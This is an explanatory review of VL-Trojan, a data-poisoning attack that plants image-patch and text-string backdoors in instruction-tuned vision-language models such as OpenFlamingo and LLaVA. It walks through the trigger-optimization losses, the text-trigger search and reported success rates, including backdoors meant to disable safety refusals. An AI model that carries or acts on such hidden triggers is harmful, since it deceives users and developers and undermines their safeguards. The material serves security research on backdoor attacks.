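# VL-Trojan: backdooring vision-language models through poisoned instruction data

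## Instruction-tuned vision-language models and the attacker's position

VL-Trojan is a data-poisoning attack on vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and write text in reply. The attacker alters a small number of the examples used to train the model to follow instructions. The trained model still describes ordinary photographs correctly, but if a photograph carries a particular image patch, or the question about it contains a particular string of characters, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, built a model that replies to a triggered photograph with "The image depicts a photo of a banana", whatever the photograph shows. They chose the banana arbitrarily, and in side experiments they used a turtle, a tiger, a telephone, a chair and a bicycle instead.

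The work exists in two versions. Liang and colleagues posted a preprint with seven authors on February 21, 2024, and have not updated it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) then published a peer-reviewed revision, also titled *VL-Trojan*, in the July 2025 issue of the International Journal of Computer Vision, with four of the original seven authors. The main reported margin over earlier attacks fell from 62.52 percentage points in the preprint to 15.68 in the journal version, so figures from this work are hard to interpret without knowing which version they come from.

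### The structure of OpenFlamingo

The victim model in the preprint is OpenFlamingo, a family of five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) presented it in *OpenFlamingo* as an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo, whose weights, code and training data DeepMind had not released. They rebuilt the design from public components.

One of those components is the visual encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenFlamingo uses a version of CLIP, a pair of encoders (one for images, one for text) that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar embeddings. Another component is an ordinary language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Both are frozen, meaning their weights don't change while the combined model trains. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) chose this arrangement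 in *Flamingo* to preserve what the two parts had learned in their long and expensive separate training.

New, trainable modules connect the frozen parts. The Perceiver Resampler condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of visual tokens, 64 in the original Flamingo, however large the image. Cross-attention layers, placed between the layers of the language model, then feed these tokens into its computation. Alayrac and colleagues multiplied the output of each new layer by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. The language model therefore starts training with exactly the same behavior it had before the new layers were added, and the influence of the image grows from there. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents Flamingo as the standard example of a frozen language model with learned visual adapters.

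In symbols, the model assigns a text *y* the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\le \ell})$$

where each token $y_\ell$ depends on all the text before it and on the images *x* that precede it in the sequence. Because text and images can alternate, a user can put a few solved examples in front of a new question, and the model will pick up the task from them. What matters most for the attack is the route an image takes to the words: through the frozen encoder, the trainable resampler and the trainable cross-attention layers, and then into the frozen language model. Training can alter how the model responds to an embedding. It cannot alter the embedding that the encoder produces for a given picture.

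### Instruction tuning and the source of its data

OpenFlamingo was trained on captioned images and web pages, which taught it to continue text plausibly rather than to do what a user asks. Some of the five OpenFlamingo models contain a language model that had already been trained on text-only instructions, but none had been trained on instructions about images.

Instruction tuning supplies that practice by training the model further on examples that each consist of an image, an instruction and the desired response. In *Otter*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenFlamingo this way and printed replies from before and after. Asked for the main features of a photograph, OpenFlamingo wrote "The man is flying a kite." Otter, the tuned model, wrote a full paragraph covering the person's black shirt, the size of the kite and the other people in the background. Li and colleagues froze the visual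 encoder and the language model, and trained the resampler, the cross-attention layers and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, about 1.3 billion parameters in total. Liang and colleagues followed Otter's training method and used parts of the same group's dataset, MIMIC-IT. One part, LADD, contains requests for descriptions of single images, and another contains requests for the differences between two images.

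Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) noted in *Visual Instruction Tuning* that public datasets contained plenty of captioned images but little instruction data, partly because writing it by hand takes a long time and the task is hard to define for crowd workers. They had GPT-4 write the data instead. The version they used accepted only text, so they gave it captions and object coordinates in place of the images. The only human annotation was a few hand-written samples to start the process. They publicly released the resulting 158,000 examples, 23,000 of them detailed image descriptions, along with LLaVA, the model they trained on them.

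Other developers then built on that release. Li and colleagues compiled their own triplets from existing question-answering datasets and LLaVA's data, among other sources. Judging by the poisoning rates in the preprint, LADD has roughly 23,000 examples, about as many as LLaVA has detailed descriptions. A developer who tunes a model on such a collection may be several steps removed from whoever wrote a given answer, and few will check tens of thousands of answers against their pictures. Liang and colleagues' attack exploits this lack of oversight. They argue that users turn to outsourced datasets or commercial services such as GPT-4 because collecting the data takes so much labor, and that either source could supply tampered examples.

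### Backdoors, from traffic signs to captions

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger. The attacker has two competing aims. The model must give the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs, but it must behave normally on clean inputs, or its owner will notice and discard it.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration of a backdoor attack on image models, and its method, adding a fixed patch to the picture, remains the standard point of comparison. In its best-known example, a network trained on American traffic signs classifies a stop sign correctly until someone attaches a yellow Post-it note, then classifies it as a speed limit sign. The backdoor lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. After Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger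 still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

Gu and colleagues picture a backdoor as two separate networks, one that classifies signs and one that looks for the Post-it, with a final step that overrides the classification whenever the second network detects the Post-it. An attacker cannot add a second network to a design that the user has specified, but training on poisoned examples can find weights that do both jobs within the one network. The user's normal check does not reveal this, because users typically accept a model if its accuracy on held-out test images reaches some threshold, and those images contain no triggers.

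Backdoors differ from the better-known problem of adversarial examples, in which an attacker searches for an input that fools a normally trained model. Gu and colleagues compared such inputs to bugs in a program that nobody sabotaged. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and chooses the trigger in advance, and can therefore choose an inconspicuous one.

A sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model writes free text, so the attacker's output can be any sentence, and there are two places to hide a trigger. The benchmark paper *BackdoorVLM* (2025) accordingly describes a backdoored vision-language model as one that works normally on clean inputs and switches to the attacker's behavior on an image trigger, a text trigger or both together. Liang and colleagues write the two aims as a single quantity to maximize, here in simplified form:

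$$p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{t}) + p(y \mid x, t)$$

The left term is the probability of the attacker's response $\hat{y}$ given a triggered image $\hat{x}$ and a triggered instruction $\hat{t}$, and the right term is the probability of the correct response given a clean image and instruction. Other researchers had already planted backdoors in CLIP and in visual question answering models. Liang and colleagues present VL-Trojan as the first backdoor attack on the instruction tuning of models built like Flamingo.

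### What the attacker controls and knows

The attacker in *BadNets* is the company or person who trains the model, and can change the data, the training settings or even the weights by hand. Liang and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who can only contribute examples to an instruction dataset. The developer, acting in good faith, chooses the training settings, runs the training and keeps the weights.

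For each poisoned example, the attacker adds a patch to the image, a string to the instruction, or both, and replaces the response with the target sentence. In the main experiments, Liang and colleagues poison 116 examples, a poisoning rate of 0.5% of LADD. They want the rate low because the altered responses are plainly wrong, and anyone who saw a picture of a kite described as a banana would suspect something. The threat model also assumes that the attacker can get the trigger into the model's input once the model is in use.

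The attacker's knowledge of the victim model varies between experiments. With what the preprint calls limited access, the attacker has the visual encoder's architecture and weights but knows nothing about the language model or the connecting modules. With black-box access, the attacker knows no part of the model and has to design triggers on a surrogate, a public encoder used in place of the victim's.

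Limited access may sound like a leak from inside the developer's company. It requires nothing of the kind, because CLIP encoders are public. All five OpenFlamingo models use the same one, known as ViT-L/14, and so does LLaVA, so an attacker who simply guessed it would have been right about both families. Freezing makes the guess more valuable still. If developers retrained the encoder, the attacker's downloaded copy would gradually drift away from the victim's. With a frozen encoder the two copies stay identical, and the attacker can compute in advance exactly which embedding the finished model will produce for any picture. (The same freezing gets in the way of ordinary patches like those in *BadNets*, since the encoder cannot adapt to them during tuning.)

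The black-box case would apply to a model like the original Flamingo. Alayrac and colleagues trained their own visual encoder, partly on image collections they did not release, and DeepMind never published the encoder. An attacker who wanted to poison Flamingo's instruction data would have had only surrogate encoders to work with.

### Attack success rate and CIDEr

Each of the attacker's two aims has its own measure, and attack success rate is the one for triggered inputs. Liang and colleagues add the trigger to test photographs, collect the model's captions and calculate the share that wrongly contain the target word, "banana". A caption does not have to reproduce the whole target sentence to count. Only mistaken mentions count because some photographs in COCO, one of the two caption datasets they test on, do contain bananas. Chance adds very little to the score, since a clean model is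 unlikely to mention bananas when the picture has none.

For clean inputs the measure is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, devised to compare a machine's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. It breaks every caption into phrases of one to four words and counts them. Phrases that turn up across many images ("in the", say) receive little weight, and rarer ones receive more. For each phrase length *n*, the weighted counts form a vector *g*, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the machine's caption *c* and the *m* human captions *s*:

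$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c, S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c) \cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c) \rVert \, \lVert g^n(s_j) \rVert}$$

The final score averages the four phrase lengths.

*Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) provides a rough human baseline for these scores. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test image and scored it against five others using CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr that is harder to game. The human captions scored 0.854, or 85.4 on the scale that later papers use. OpenFlamingo, tuned on clean data, scores about 87 on COCO in the preprint. This doesn't mean it describes images better than a person, because CIDEr gives higher scores to captions that resemble what most people would write, and Vedantam and colleagues pointed out that the most typical description is often not the one people like best. Scores can also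 exceed 100, as the same model's does when it is tuned on the spot-the-difference data instead.

CIDEr also measures only captioning, so a compromised model could keep its score and still have become worse at answering questions or reading text in a picture.

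## How the image and text triggers work

### The conflict that a frozen encoder creates

During instruction tuning, the developer trains OpenFlamingo's connecting modules on correct and poisoned examples together. Suppose a photograph of a kite is paired with an accurate description, and a similar photograph with a small colored patch in the corner is paired with the banana sentence. If the patch barely changes the embedding, the connecting modules receive nearly identical inputs, but training pushes them to produce the kite description for one and the banana sentence for the other.

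The two aims that Liang and colleagues add together therefore place conflicting demands on the same weights. Let *E* be the frozen encoder, $x$ a clean image, and $\hat{x}$ the same image with the trigger added. When the embeddings $E(\hat{x})$ and $E(x)$ are close, a change to the connecting modules that makes the banana sentence more likely for $\hat{x}$ tends to make the correct response less likely for $x$.

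If the patch did not change the embedding at all, the model could not tell poisoned inputs from clean ones, and in training it could do no better than give each kind of response a probability equal to its share of the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the banana sentence would get a probability of 0.25%, and a model that outputs the most likely text would never produce it. Real patches do change the embedding somewhat, and the modules can learn to use that change if they get enough examples, but at this rate correct examples outnumber poisoned ones by 399 to 1.

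Because of this conflict, ordinary triggers need more poisoned examples, but they can still work. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) tested six existing kinds of image trigger on OpenFlamingo. With 10% of the examples poisoned, every one succeeded more than 76% of the time. In a dataset the size of LADD, 10% would be about 2,300 plainly wrong answers, compared with 116 in VL-Trojan's main experiments.

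*ProjLens* (2026) provides evidence from a different model family, using LLaVA-1.5. The researchers trained only the projector, the small two-layer network that connects LLaVA's encoder to its language model, and poisoned 10% of the data. Faint noise over the whole image produced the attacker's response, a refusal to answer, 91.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a small patch. A separate classifier, trained to identify triggered images from the projector's output alone, detected 89% of the images with noise and 11% of those with the patch.

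*ProjLens* concludes that a backdoor takes hold only if the trigger produces features that the model can separate from ordinary ones. The evidence is a little weaker than that conclusion because the measurement was taken after the poisoned training. If the projector had failed to learn the trigger for some other reason, the classifier would also have had trouble separating the features. Some patches do work as triggers. In another *ProjLens* test, a colored patch in a fixed position made the model append a planted sentence 98.3% of the time.

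### The cluster inside a poisoned encoder

If the encoder could train along with the rest of the model, it could learn to detect the patch, and the conflict would largely disappear. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, had already studied what happens inside an encoder that learns to detect a trigger. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on 3 million captioned images, after adding a trigger to 1,500 of them and replacing each of those images' captions with one about a banana. The model classified about 99% of triggered test images as bananas.

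Bansal and colleagues then took 500 clean photographs, made a triggered copy of each and compared the embeddings. Those of the triggered copies formed a separate cluster, far from the originals, whatever the photographs showed. Training had moved them all towards captions about the same object, and the encoder responded only to the trigger in these copies.

VL-Trojan measures the gap between a photograph and its triggered copy using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the poisoned encoder, the average distance between the photograph and its copy corresponds to a similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.8 for the same trigger in an encoder trained on clean data.

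That second figure gives a rough idea of what "almost the same embedding" means, although it comes from a smaller CLIP model than OpenFlamingo's and from a trigger blended into the whole image. Liang and colleagues show the overlap for their own encoder only in a plot, where the embeddings of clean and triggered images overlap when the encoder is frozen and form two separate groups when it is trainable.

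An attacker with a copy of the victim's frozen encoder can search, without retraining the encoder, for a patch that makes it separate triggered images from clean ones. In *CleanCLIP*, this separation came from training the encoder on images with the trigger.

### The two losses for the image trigger

Liang and colleagues call their approach isolating and clustering. A small neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into a patch. They paste the patch onto the photographs chosen for poisoning, run these through the frozen encoder and calculate a loss, a number that measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants. They adjust the generator to reduce the loss, and repeat. The search uses only those photographs, which limits the computation needed.

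The isolating loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,E(x_i)\big) + \cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,F(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

where *N* is the number of photographs in a batch, cos is cosine similarity and *F* is CLIP's text encoder. The left term compares each triggered photograph with its clean original, so making it small pushes the two apart. The right term uses CLIP's matching of pictures with captions to compare the triggered photograph with the correct response. Making it small moves the triggered kite away from the general idea of a kite as well as from one particular photograph.

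The clustering loss compares triggered photographs with one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i),\,E(\hat{x}_{i+1})\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, a smaller loss means greater similarity, so this term pulls the triggered photographs together. It compares only neighbors in the batch, which takes far fewer calculations than comparing every pair. The order is random, so different photographs are next to each other over many batches. The generator minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

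The search finds a patch that moves photographs to an unusual region of the encoder's output. Neither formula refers to a banana, and the model learns to link that region to the banana sentence only later, when the developer tunes it on the poisoned data as usual.

### An example with two photographs

Embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but a made-up example with two shows why the attack needs both losses. Suppose photograph A has the embedding (1, 0) and photograph B has the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. The encoder's embeddings of the two photographs are already very similar.

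The table shows three triggers that an attacker might try. To keep things simple, it leaves out the comparison with the correct response.

| Trigger | A with trigger | B with trigger | Similarity to own original | Similarity between the triggered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | (0.96, 0.28) | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Isolating only | (0, 1) | (0.28, −0.96) | 0 | −0.96 |
| Isolating and clustering | (0, 1) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0 | 0.96 |

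The ordinary patch shifts each photograph slightly, so that A lands where B was and B where A was. The triggered pair is tightly clustered, with a similarity of 0.96, because the clean photographs were already similar and the patch barely changes them. The clustering loss cannot improve on the third trigger's score. Yet the patch is useless to the attacker, because the cluster is in the same place as the clean photographs.

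The second trigger moves the embeddings of both photographs to right angles with their originals, which the isolating loss rewards, but it moves them in nearly opposite directions. The connecting modules would then have to learn from a few dozen examples that two distant regions both mean "banana".

The third trigger rotates the feature vectors of both photographs by the same 90 degrees. The vectors stay as close to each other as before, but their similarity to the originals drops from 0.96 to 0. The modules can then learn to produce the banana sentence for one new region, far from the clean photographs, without changing their other answers.

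### Testing the components separately

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment whose results are consistent with this explanation. They tuned the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo on LADD with a poisoning rate of 0.25%, or about 58 examples, and built the image trigger with either loss alone or both together. They tested on COCO and on Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs.

| Image trigger | Success on COCO | Success on Flickr30K | CIDEr on COCO |
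|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.66% | 0.10% | 88.95 |
| Clustering only | 16.64% | 21.10% | 88.22 |
| Isolating only | 88.96% | 89.30% | 88.02 |
| Isolating and clustering | 96.68% | 98.30% | 89.74 |

Isolation alone raises the attack's success rate on COCO from almost zero to nearly 90%, and adding the clustering loss raises it by another 7.72 percentage points. Clustering alone beats the BadNets patch, so the search must have shifted the triggered images at least somewhat, but Liang and colleagues attribute its weak result to the remaining overlap between triggered and clean images. CIDEr scores hardly differ between triggers.

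Liang and colleagues did not test the two halves of the isolating loss separately, so it is unclear whether the comparison with the correct response is important or whether distance from the original photograph is enough.

Wang, Pang and colleagues, in *MTAttack* (2026), provide some evidence that distance is the main factor. Their attack plants several triggers at once, each with its own response, and they found that it could succeed even though the triggered images were far from real images of the target. They describe the triggered images as a class that is new to the encoder and that the model learns to associate with the attacker's text.

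When Wang and colleagues used only the part of their method that draws triggered images into tight clusters, it succeeded 98.48% of the time with four triggers on LLaVA-1.5, which seems to contradict the table above. But an ordinary blended trigger reached 93.70% in the same setting, so no method could do much better. OpenFlamingo at a 0.25% poisoning rate is a much harder test of clustering alone, since the ordinary patch rarely succeeds there.

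The same paper shows a limit of VL-Trojan's losses, which push triggered images away from clean ones but do nothing to keep different triggers apart. When Wang and colleagues used VL-Trojan to plant four triggers in the MiniGPT-v2 model, the triggers' clusters overlapped heavily, and on Flickr30K the model gave the wrong trigger's response 22.5% of the time.

### What the connecting module learns

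Once a trigger has separated the poisoned images from clean ones, tuning still has to link them to the attacker's text. *ProjLens* examines this step in detail in LLaVA's projector. It compares the projector's output before and after poisoned training and finds that training shifted the embeddings of all images, clean and triggered, in nearly the same direction. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, translating this direction into the language model's vocabulary gave top results that included "I" and "m", the opening of "I'm sorry".

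Parts of an image moved by different distances, closely proportional to the length of the vector that the encoder had produced for each part (correlation above 0.95). *ProjLens* hypothesizes that a trigger changes these lengths, and so changes the shift enough to produce the attacker's response. The shift also raised the probability of the refusal on clean images from 13.3% to 50.9% on a normalized scale, although the model still answered them normally.

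It's unclear whether VL-Trojan's triggers work this way. Both of its image losses use cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so a patch could satisfy them without changing the lengths. *ProjLens* tested noise, patches, icons and an oil-painting effect, but no triggers optimized the way VL-Trojan's are.

### "Active reshaping" in the journal version

In the abstract of the 2025 article, Liang and colleagues dropped the phrase "isolating and clustering" and credited the image trigger to "active reshaping of poisoned features". This may be a new name for the same two losses, which do reshape the features of poisoned images, or it could equally refer to a new loss. The abstract includes no formula to show which.

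A description by Wang and colleagues suggests that the method may have changed. They list the journal version among attacks that pull triggered images towards the target class, which would make the encoder's output for a photograph with the patch more like its output for a banana. The preprint's losses don't do this. But Wang and colleagues are describing four attacks at once, and elsewhere in the same paper they say existing attacks focus on the distinction between clean and poisoned images, which matches the preprint well. It is therefore uncertain whether the method changed along with the name. The formulas and component tests above come from the preprint. The preprint and journal abstracts describe the text trigger in almost identical words.

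### The search for a text trigger

The image trigger depends on the attacker having the same image encoder as the target model. A patch that greatly changes one encoder's output may barely change another's, and in Liang and colleagues' black-box tests, patches designed on surrogate encoders often failed. They added the text trigger to compensate. OpenFlamingo's answer depends on the instruction as well as the image, so a distinctive instruction can still determine the response when the encoder doesn't distinguish a patched image from a clean one.

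The principle is the same as for isolating images. If *G* is a text encoder, $t_i$ a clean instruction and $\hat{t}_i$ the same instruction with the trigger added, the attacker looks for the string that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(G(\hat{t}_i),\,G(t_i)\big)$$

The objective for the text trigger has no clustering term. Liang and colleagues don't explain why, but requests to describe a picture are probably so alike that they stay clustered when the same string is added to all of them.

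An attacker can adjust a pixel's color in tiny steps and check whether the loss falls, but characters can't be changed gradually. Liang and colleagues therefore build the trigger string one character at a time. At each step, they try every candidate character, measure how far each one moves the instructions' embeddings, and keep the best. This needs only the encoder's outputs, so the attacker doesn't have to know its weights.

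Building the string one character at a time takes far fewer trials than testing every possible string. With 50 possible characters, there are 312.5 million strings of length five, but choosing the best character at each of five steps takes 250 trials. This shortcut can miss good strings, because the best first character may not belong to the best complete string. Liang and colleagues reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps several promising partial strings at each step.

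In the component test at a 0.25% poisoning rate, the text trigger alone succeeded only 0.96% of the time on COCO, barely better than the BadNets patch. Adding it to the full image trigger raised success from 96.68% to 97.86%. Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so an improvement that small could be chance. They conclude that the text trigger needs a higher poisoning rate to work by itself, and that its value is in the black-box case.

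Its failure at 0.25% is weak evidence about text triggers in general. In the domain-shift paper, Liang and colleagues tested other text triggers on OpenFlamingo at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. One simple kind succeeded 4.78% of the time with 6 characters and 54.38% with 12. Another kind, which an automated search assembled from special characters, succeeded more than 99% of the time with only 6. They suggest that special characters stand out because they are rare in the training data.

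A longer string is also easier for a person to notice. The instructions in these datasets are mostly short, simple questions, and a dozen stray characters in the middle of one would look odd. Liang and colleagues therefore limit the number of characters and have the search get as much movement as possible from each one.

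## How often the attack succeeds, and on which models

### The main test and its two headline figures

In the preprint's main test, Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo on LADD with 116 poisoned examples, then had it caption photographs from COCO and Flickr30K. They repeated the test with five older image triggers. BadNets adds a patch, Blended mixes a faint second image into the photograph, ISSBA hides a pattern by steganography, FTrojan alters the image's frequencies, and SIG adds a wave pattern.

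| Trigger | Success on COCO | Success on Flickr30K | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 87.17 |
| BadNets | 37.30% | 52.80% | 87.97 |
| Blended | 30.72% | 24.50% | 88.45 |
| ISSBA | 10.36% | 12.10% | 89.89 |
| FTrojan | 0.78% | 0.10% | 89.83 |
| SIG | 0.88% | 0.20% | 86.05 |
| VL-Trojan | 99.82% | 99.90% | 87.19 |

VL-Trojan succeeded on 99.82% of the COCO test photographs. Every COCO success rate in the preprint is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests that the test used 5,000 photographs. If so, the attack failed on nine of them.

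On clean photographs the poisoned model scored 87.19, almost exactly the same as the unpoisoned one, though such a close match is probably luck. Models poisoned with ISSBA or FTrojan scored more than 2 points above the unpoisoned model. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to improve captions, so differences of that size are probably ordinary variation between training runs.

The 62.52-point margin that the preprint highlights is the gap between VL-Trojan and BadNets on COCO (99.82% versus 37.30%). On Flickr30K, the gap is 47.10 points because BadNets did better there than on COCO.

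In the journal version's abstract, Liang and colleagues don't break down the smaller figure, 15.68%, or mention the earlier one. If the new figure is again a gap in percentage points, the older attacks in the new comparison scored at most 84.32%, because VL-Trojan can't score above 100%. The gap could be smaller because the competing attacks were stronger, VL-Trojan did worse, or the results were averaged differently. Liang and colleagues also claim robustness across architectures in the journal abstract, which they did not do in the preprint's, so the experiments probably changed.

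BadNets can succeed much more often than 37.30% of the time. In the *Supplementary Material of "Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models"*, its success rate on COCO is 97.48% at the same poisoning rate of 0.5%. But that experiment used a varied tuning set of about 350,000 examples, so 0.5% meant roughly 1,750 poisoned examples, 15 times as many as in the preprint. VL-Trojan's lead over BadNets therefore depends heavily on the setup.

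### Fewer poisoned examples and longer answers

VL-Trojan's advantage over older triggers is clearest when few examples are poisoned. Liang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 1% on the 3-billion-parameter model. At 0.1%, or 23 examples, VL-Trojan succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the older triggers' success rates were close to zero. CIDEr scores tended to fall as the poisoning rate rose, which they attributed to the growing number of wrong answers in the training data.

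With only 23 examples, the attack's success also starts to depend on the attacker's choice of answer. Liang and colleagues tried six target responses, from the single word "banana" up to "delicious ripe banana on the table", and success tended to fall as the response got longer. They don't explain why, but if they scored these captions as in the main test, any mention of a banana counted as a success, so mistakes at the end of a long phrase wouldn't explain the drop. Success also varied when they replaced the banana with other objects.

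In a similar test of a different attack, reported in the supplementary material, the choice of object made almost no difference. Success on COCO stayed between 96.29% and 96.83% whether the target was a banana, a chair, drugs, a bomb or a weapon. The object may matter only when the model has very few examples to learn from, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

### From spotting differences to writing captions

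Developers often tune a model on one task and then use it for another. To see whether the backdoor survives this, Liang and colleagues poisoned the spot-the-difference data. They again altered 116 examples, 0.16% of the total, and put the image trigger on one image of each pair. In the planted answer, they described the image with the trigger as showing a banana and the other as not showing one.

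The tuned model then captioned single photographs. VL-Trojan succeeded 99.98% of the time on COCO and 99.90% on Flickr30K. On COCO, BadNets' success rate fell to 26.80% from 37.30% in the main test, but Blended's rose to 37.18% from 30.72%, so changing the task does not reliably protect against even simple triggers. The CIDEr score on COCO was 104.93, compared with 106.47 for a model tuned on clean data.

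The planted answer compares two images and makes no sense for a single photograph, so the model must have learned something more general than a stock reply to one kind of question. But both tasks involve describing what a picture shows, and Liang and colleagues did not test more distant tasks, such as reading text in an image. They also used both triggers together, so it's unclear which one carried over.

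### Triggers made on a surrogate encoder

In all the tests above, the attacker had a copy of the victim's encoder. For the black-box tests, Liang and colleagues designed both triggers on other CLIP encoders and then poisoned OpenFlamingo's data. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on captioning.

| Encoder used to design the triggers | Image trigger only | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
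| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

The image trigger did not work better when it was made on a surrogate encoder similar in design to the victim's. ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 are transformers, like the victim's encoder, but patches made on them were useless. A patch made on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, worked on most photographs. Liang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and three surrogates are too few to reveal a pattern.

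Adding the text trigger raised success above 97% in every case, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the text trigger transfers better. That is probably right, but they didn't test the text trigger without the patch in this experiment. The text trigger may have been enough on its own, or a patch too weak to succeed alone may have helped it. In the component test, the text trigger alone succeeded 0.96% of the time, but that doesn't settle the question because the test used half as many poisoned examples.

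*BackdoorVLM* makes the missing comparison for two other models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It rebuilt VL-Trojan with an optimized image patch and a three-character text trigger, poisoned about 1% of the data with both, and tested each trigger separately. The attacks had five aims: making the model refuse to answer, adding a planted sentence, switching off safety refusals, replacing cars with bananas, and making the model describe the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed. For every aim on both models, the text trigger alone had a success rate within 5 percentage points of that for both triggers together. The image trigger alone never succeeded more than 3.9% of the time.

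The models may still have been able to detect the patch. Every poisoned example contained both triggers, so the models could predict the attacker's answer from the text alone, and training did little to make them learn the patch as well. The researchers then added examples that contained only one trigger and kept the normal answer, so that a model had to check for both. The table shows VL-Trojan's success on LLaVA-1.5 before and after this change.

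| Attacker's aim | Text only, before | Both, before | Text only, after | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Planted sentence | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| No safety refusals | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Cars become bananas | 66.2% | 68.3% | 2.1% | 62.6% |
| Mona Lisa | 96.8% | 98.6% | 26.8% | 77.8% |

Once LLaVA-1.5 had to use VL-Trojan's optimized patch, it did so very effectively. It used an ordinary patch of random noise, paired with a trigger word, much less effectively. After the same change, the refusal attack succeeded 79.1% of the time with the word alone and 81.7% with both. This is some of the best outside evidence that the optimized patch is easier to learn than a plain one. It isn't conclusive, because VL-Trojan's patch was always in the same corner while the noise patch moved around the image, and Qwen2.5-VL learned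 to use the noise patch too.

An attacker who can add text to the user's question may not need an optimized trigger. In the same benchmark, a single unusual word made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 100% of the time. It also made the model call cars bananas more often than VL-Trojan did, with a success rate of 73.0% compared with 68.3%. The gap was wider on Qwen2.5-VL, at 77.5% compared with 55.9%.

*BackdoorVLM* also measures clean performance on a question-answering test, in addition to captions. LLaVA-1.5 poisoned with VL-Trojan scored 75.2, compared with 76.7 for the original model. Almost every other attack in the benchmark produced the same small drop, so the extra tuning is a more likely cause than the backdoor.

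### Three model sizes with one encoder

Liang and colleagues also attacked OpenFlamingo models with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and VL-Trojan had a high success rate on all three. The models share one visual encoder, so a patch designed for one suits the others. Liang and colleagues tuned each model separately on poisoned data. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can be reused, but it doesn't test whether a finished backdoor would spread from one model to another. A reusable trigger is enough to make a poisoned public dataset dangerous, because several developers could tune different models on it.

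Liang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, because most attacks succeeded more often on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 3-billion one. They treat the language models inside these two, MPT-7B and MPT-1B, as the same design at different sizes. But only MPT-1B had already been instruction-tuned on text, so either size or this tuning could explain the result. BadNets also succeeded more often on the 4-billion model than on the 9-billion one, the opposite of what we would expect if only size mattered. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the 4-billion model's different language model, RedPajama-3B. Their claim about size rests on one pair of models, and VL-Trojan's own success rates add little support because they were high at every size.

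### Other researchers' tests on newer models

OpenFlamingo's performance was modest even in 2023, when Gao and colleagues measured it at 80 to 89% of the original Flamingo's on average. Wang and colleagues tested VL-Trojan on three other models to compare it with their own attack, MTAttack. They poisoned 400 images, more than three times as many as in the preprint's main test, and tested on 1,000 new ones.

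In their version of the attack, Wang and colleagues replaced the original patch with faint noise over the whole image. They describe only image triggers, so the text trigger seems to have played no part. The planted answer was a long caption about a famous person. The table gives the results with a single trigger. For the last column, they designed the trigger and poisoned the model using Flickr30K, then tested on COCO.

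| Model | Flickr30K | COCO | Poisoned on Flickr30K, tested on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 94.40% | 98.60% | 90.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.90% | 98.80% | 99.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.00% | 99.50% | 0.80% |

The attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL is 4.00% in one column but 99.50% in the next, so the model is not generally immune. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In another experiment, only the planted answer changed, while the model, dataset and noise trigger stayed the same. The success rate was 4.00% for the famous person, 8.70% for a description of a road sign, 53.30% for an offer of harmful instructions and 76.20% for a sentence with a web link. If the encoder had been unable to detect the noise, all four should have failed, so at least part of the problem must lie in how the model learned to connect the trigger with a particular text.

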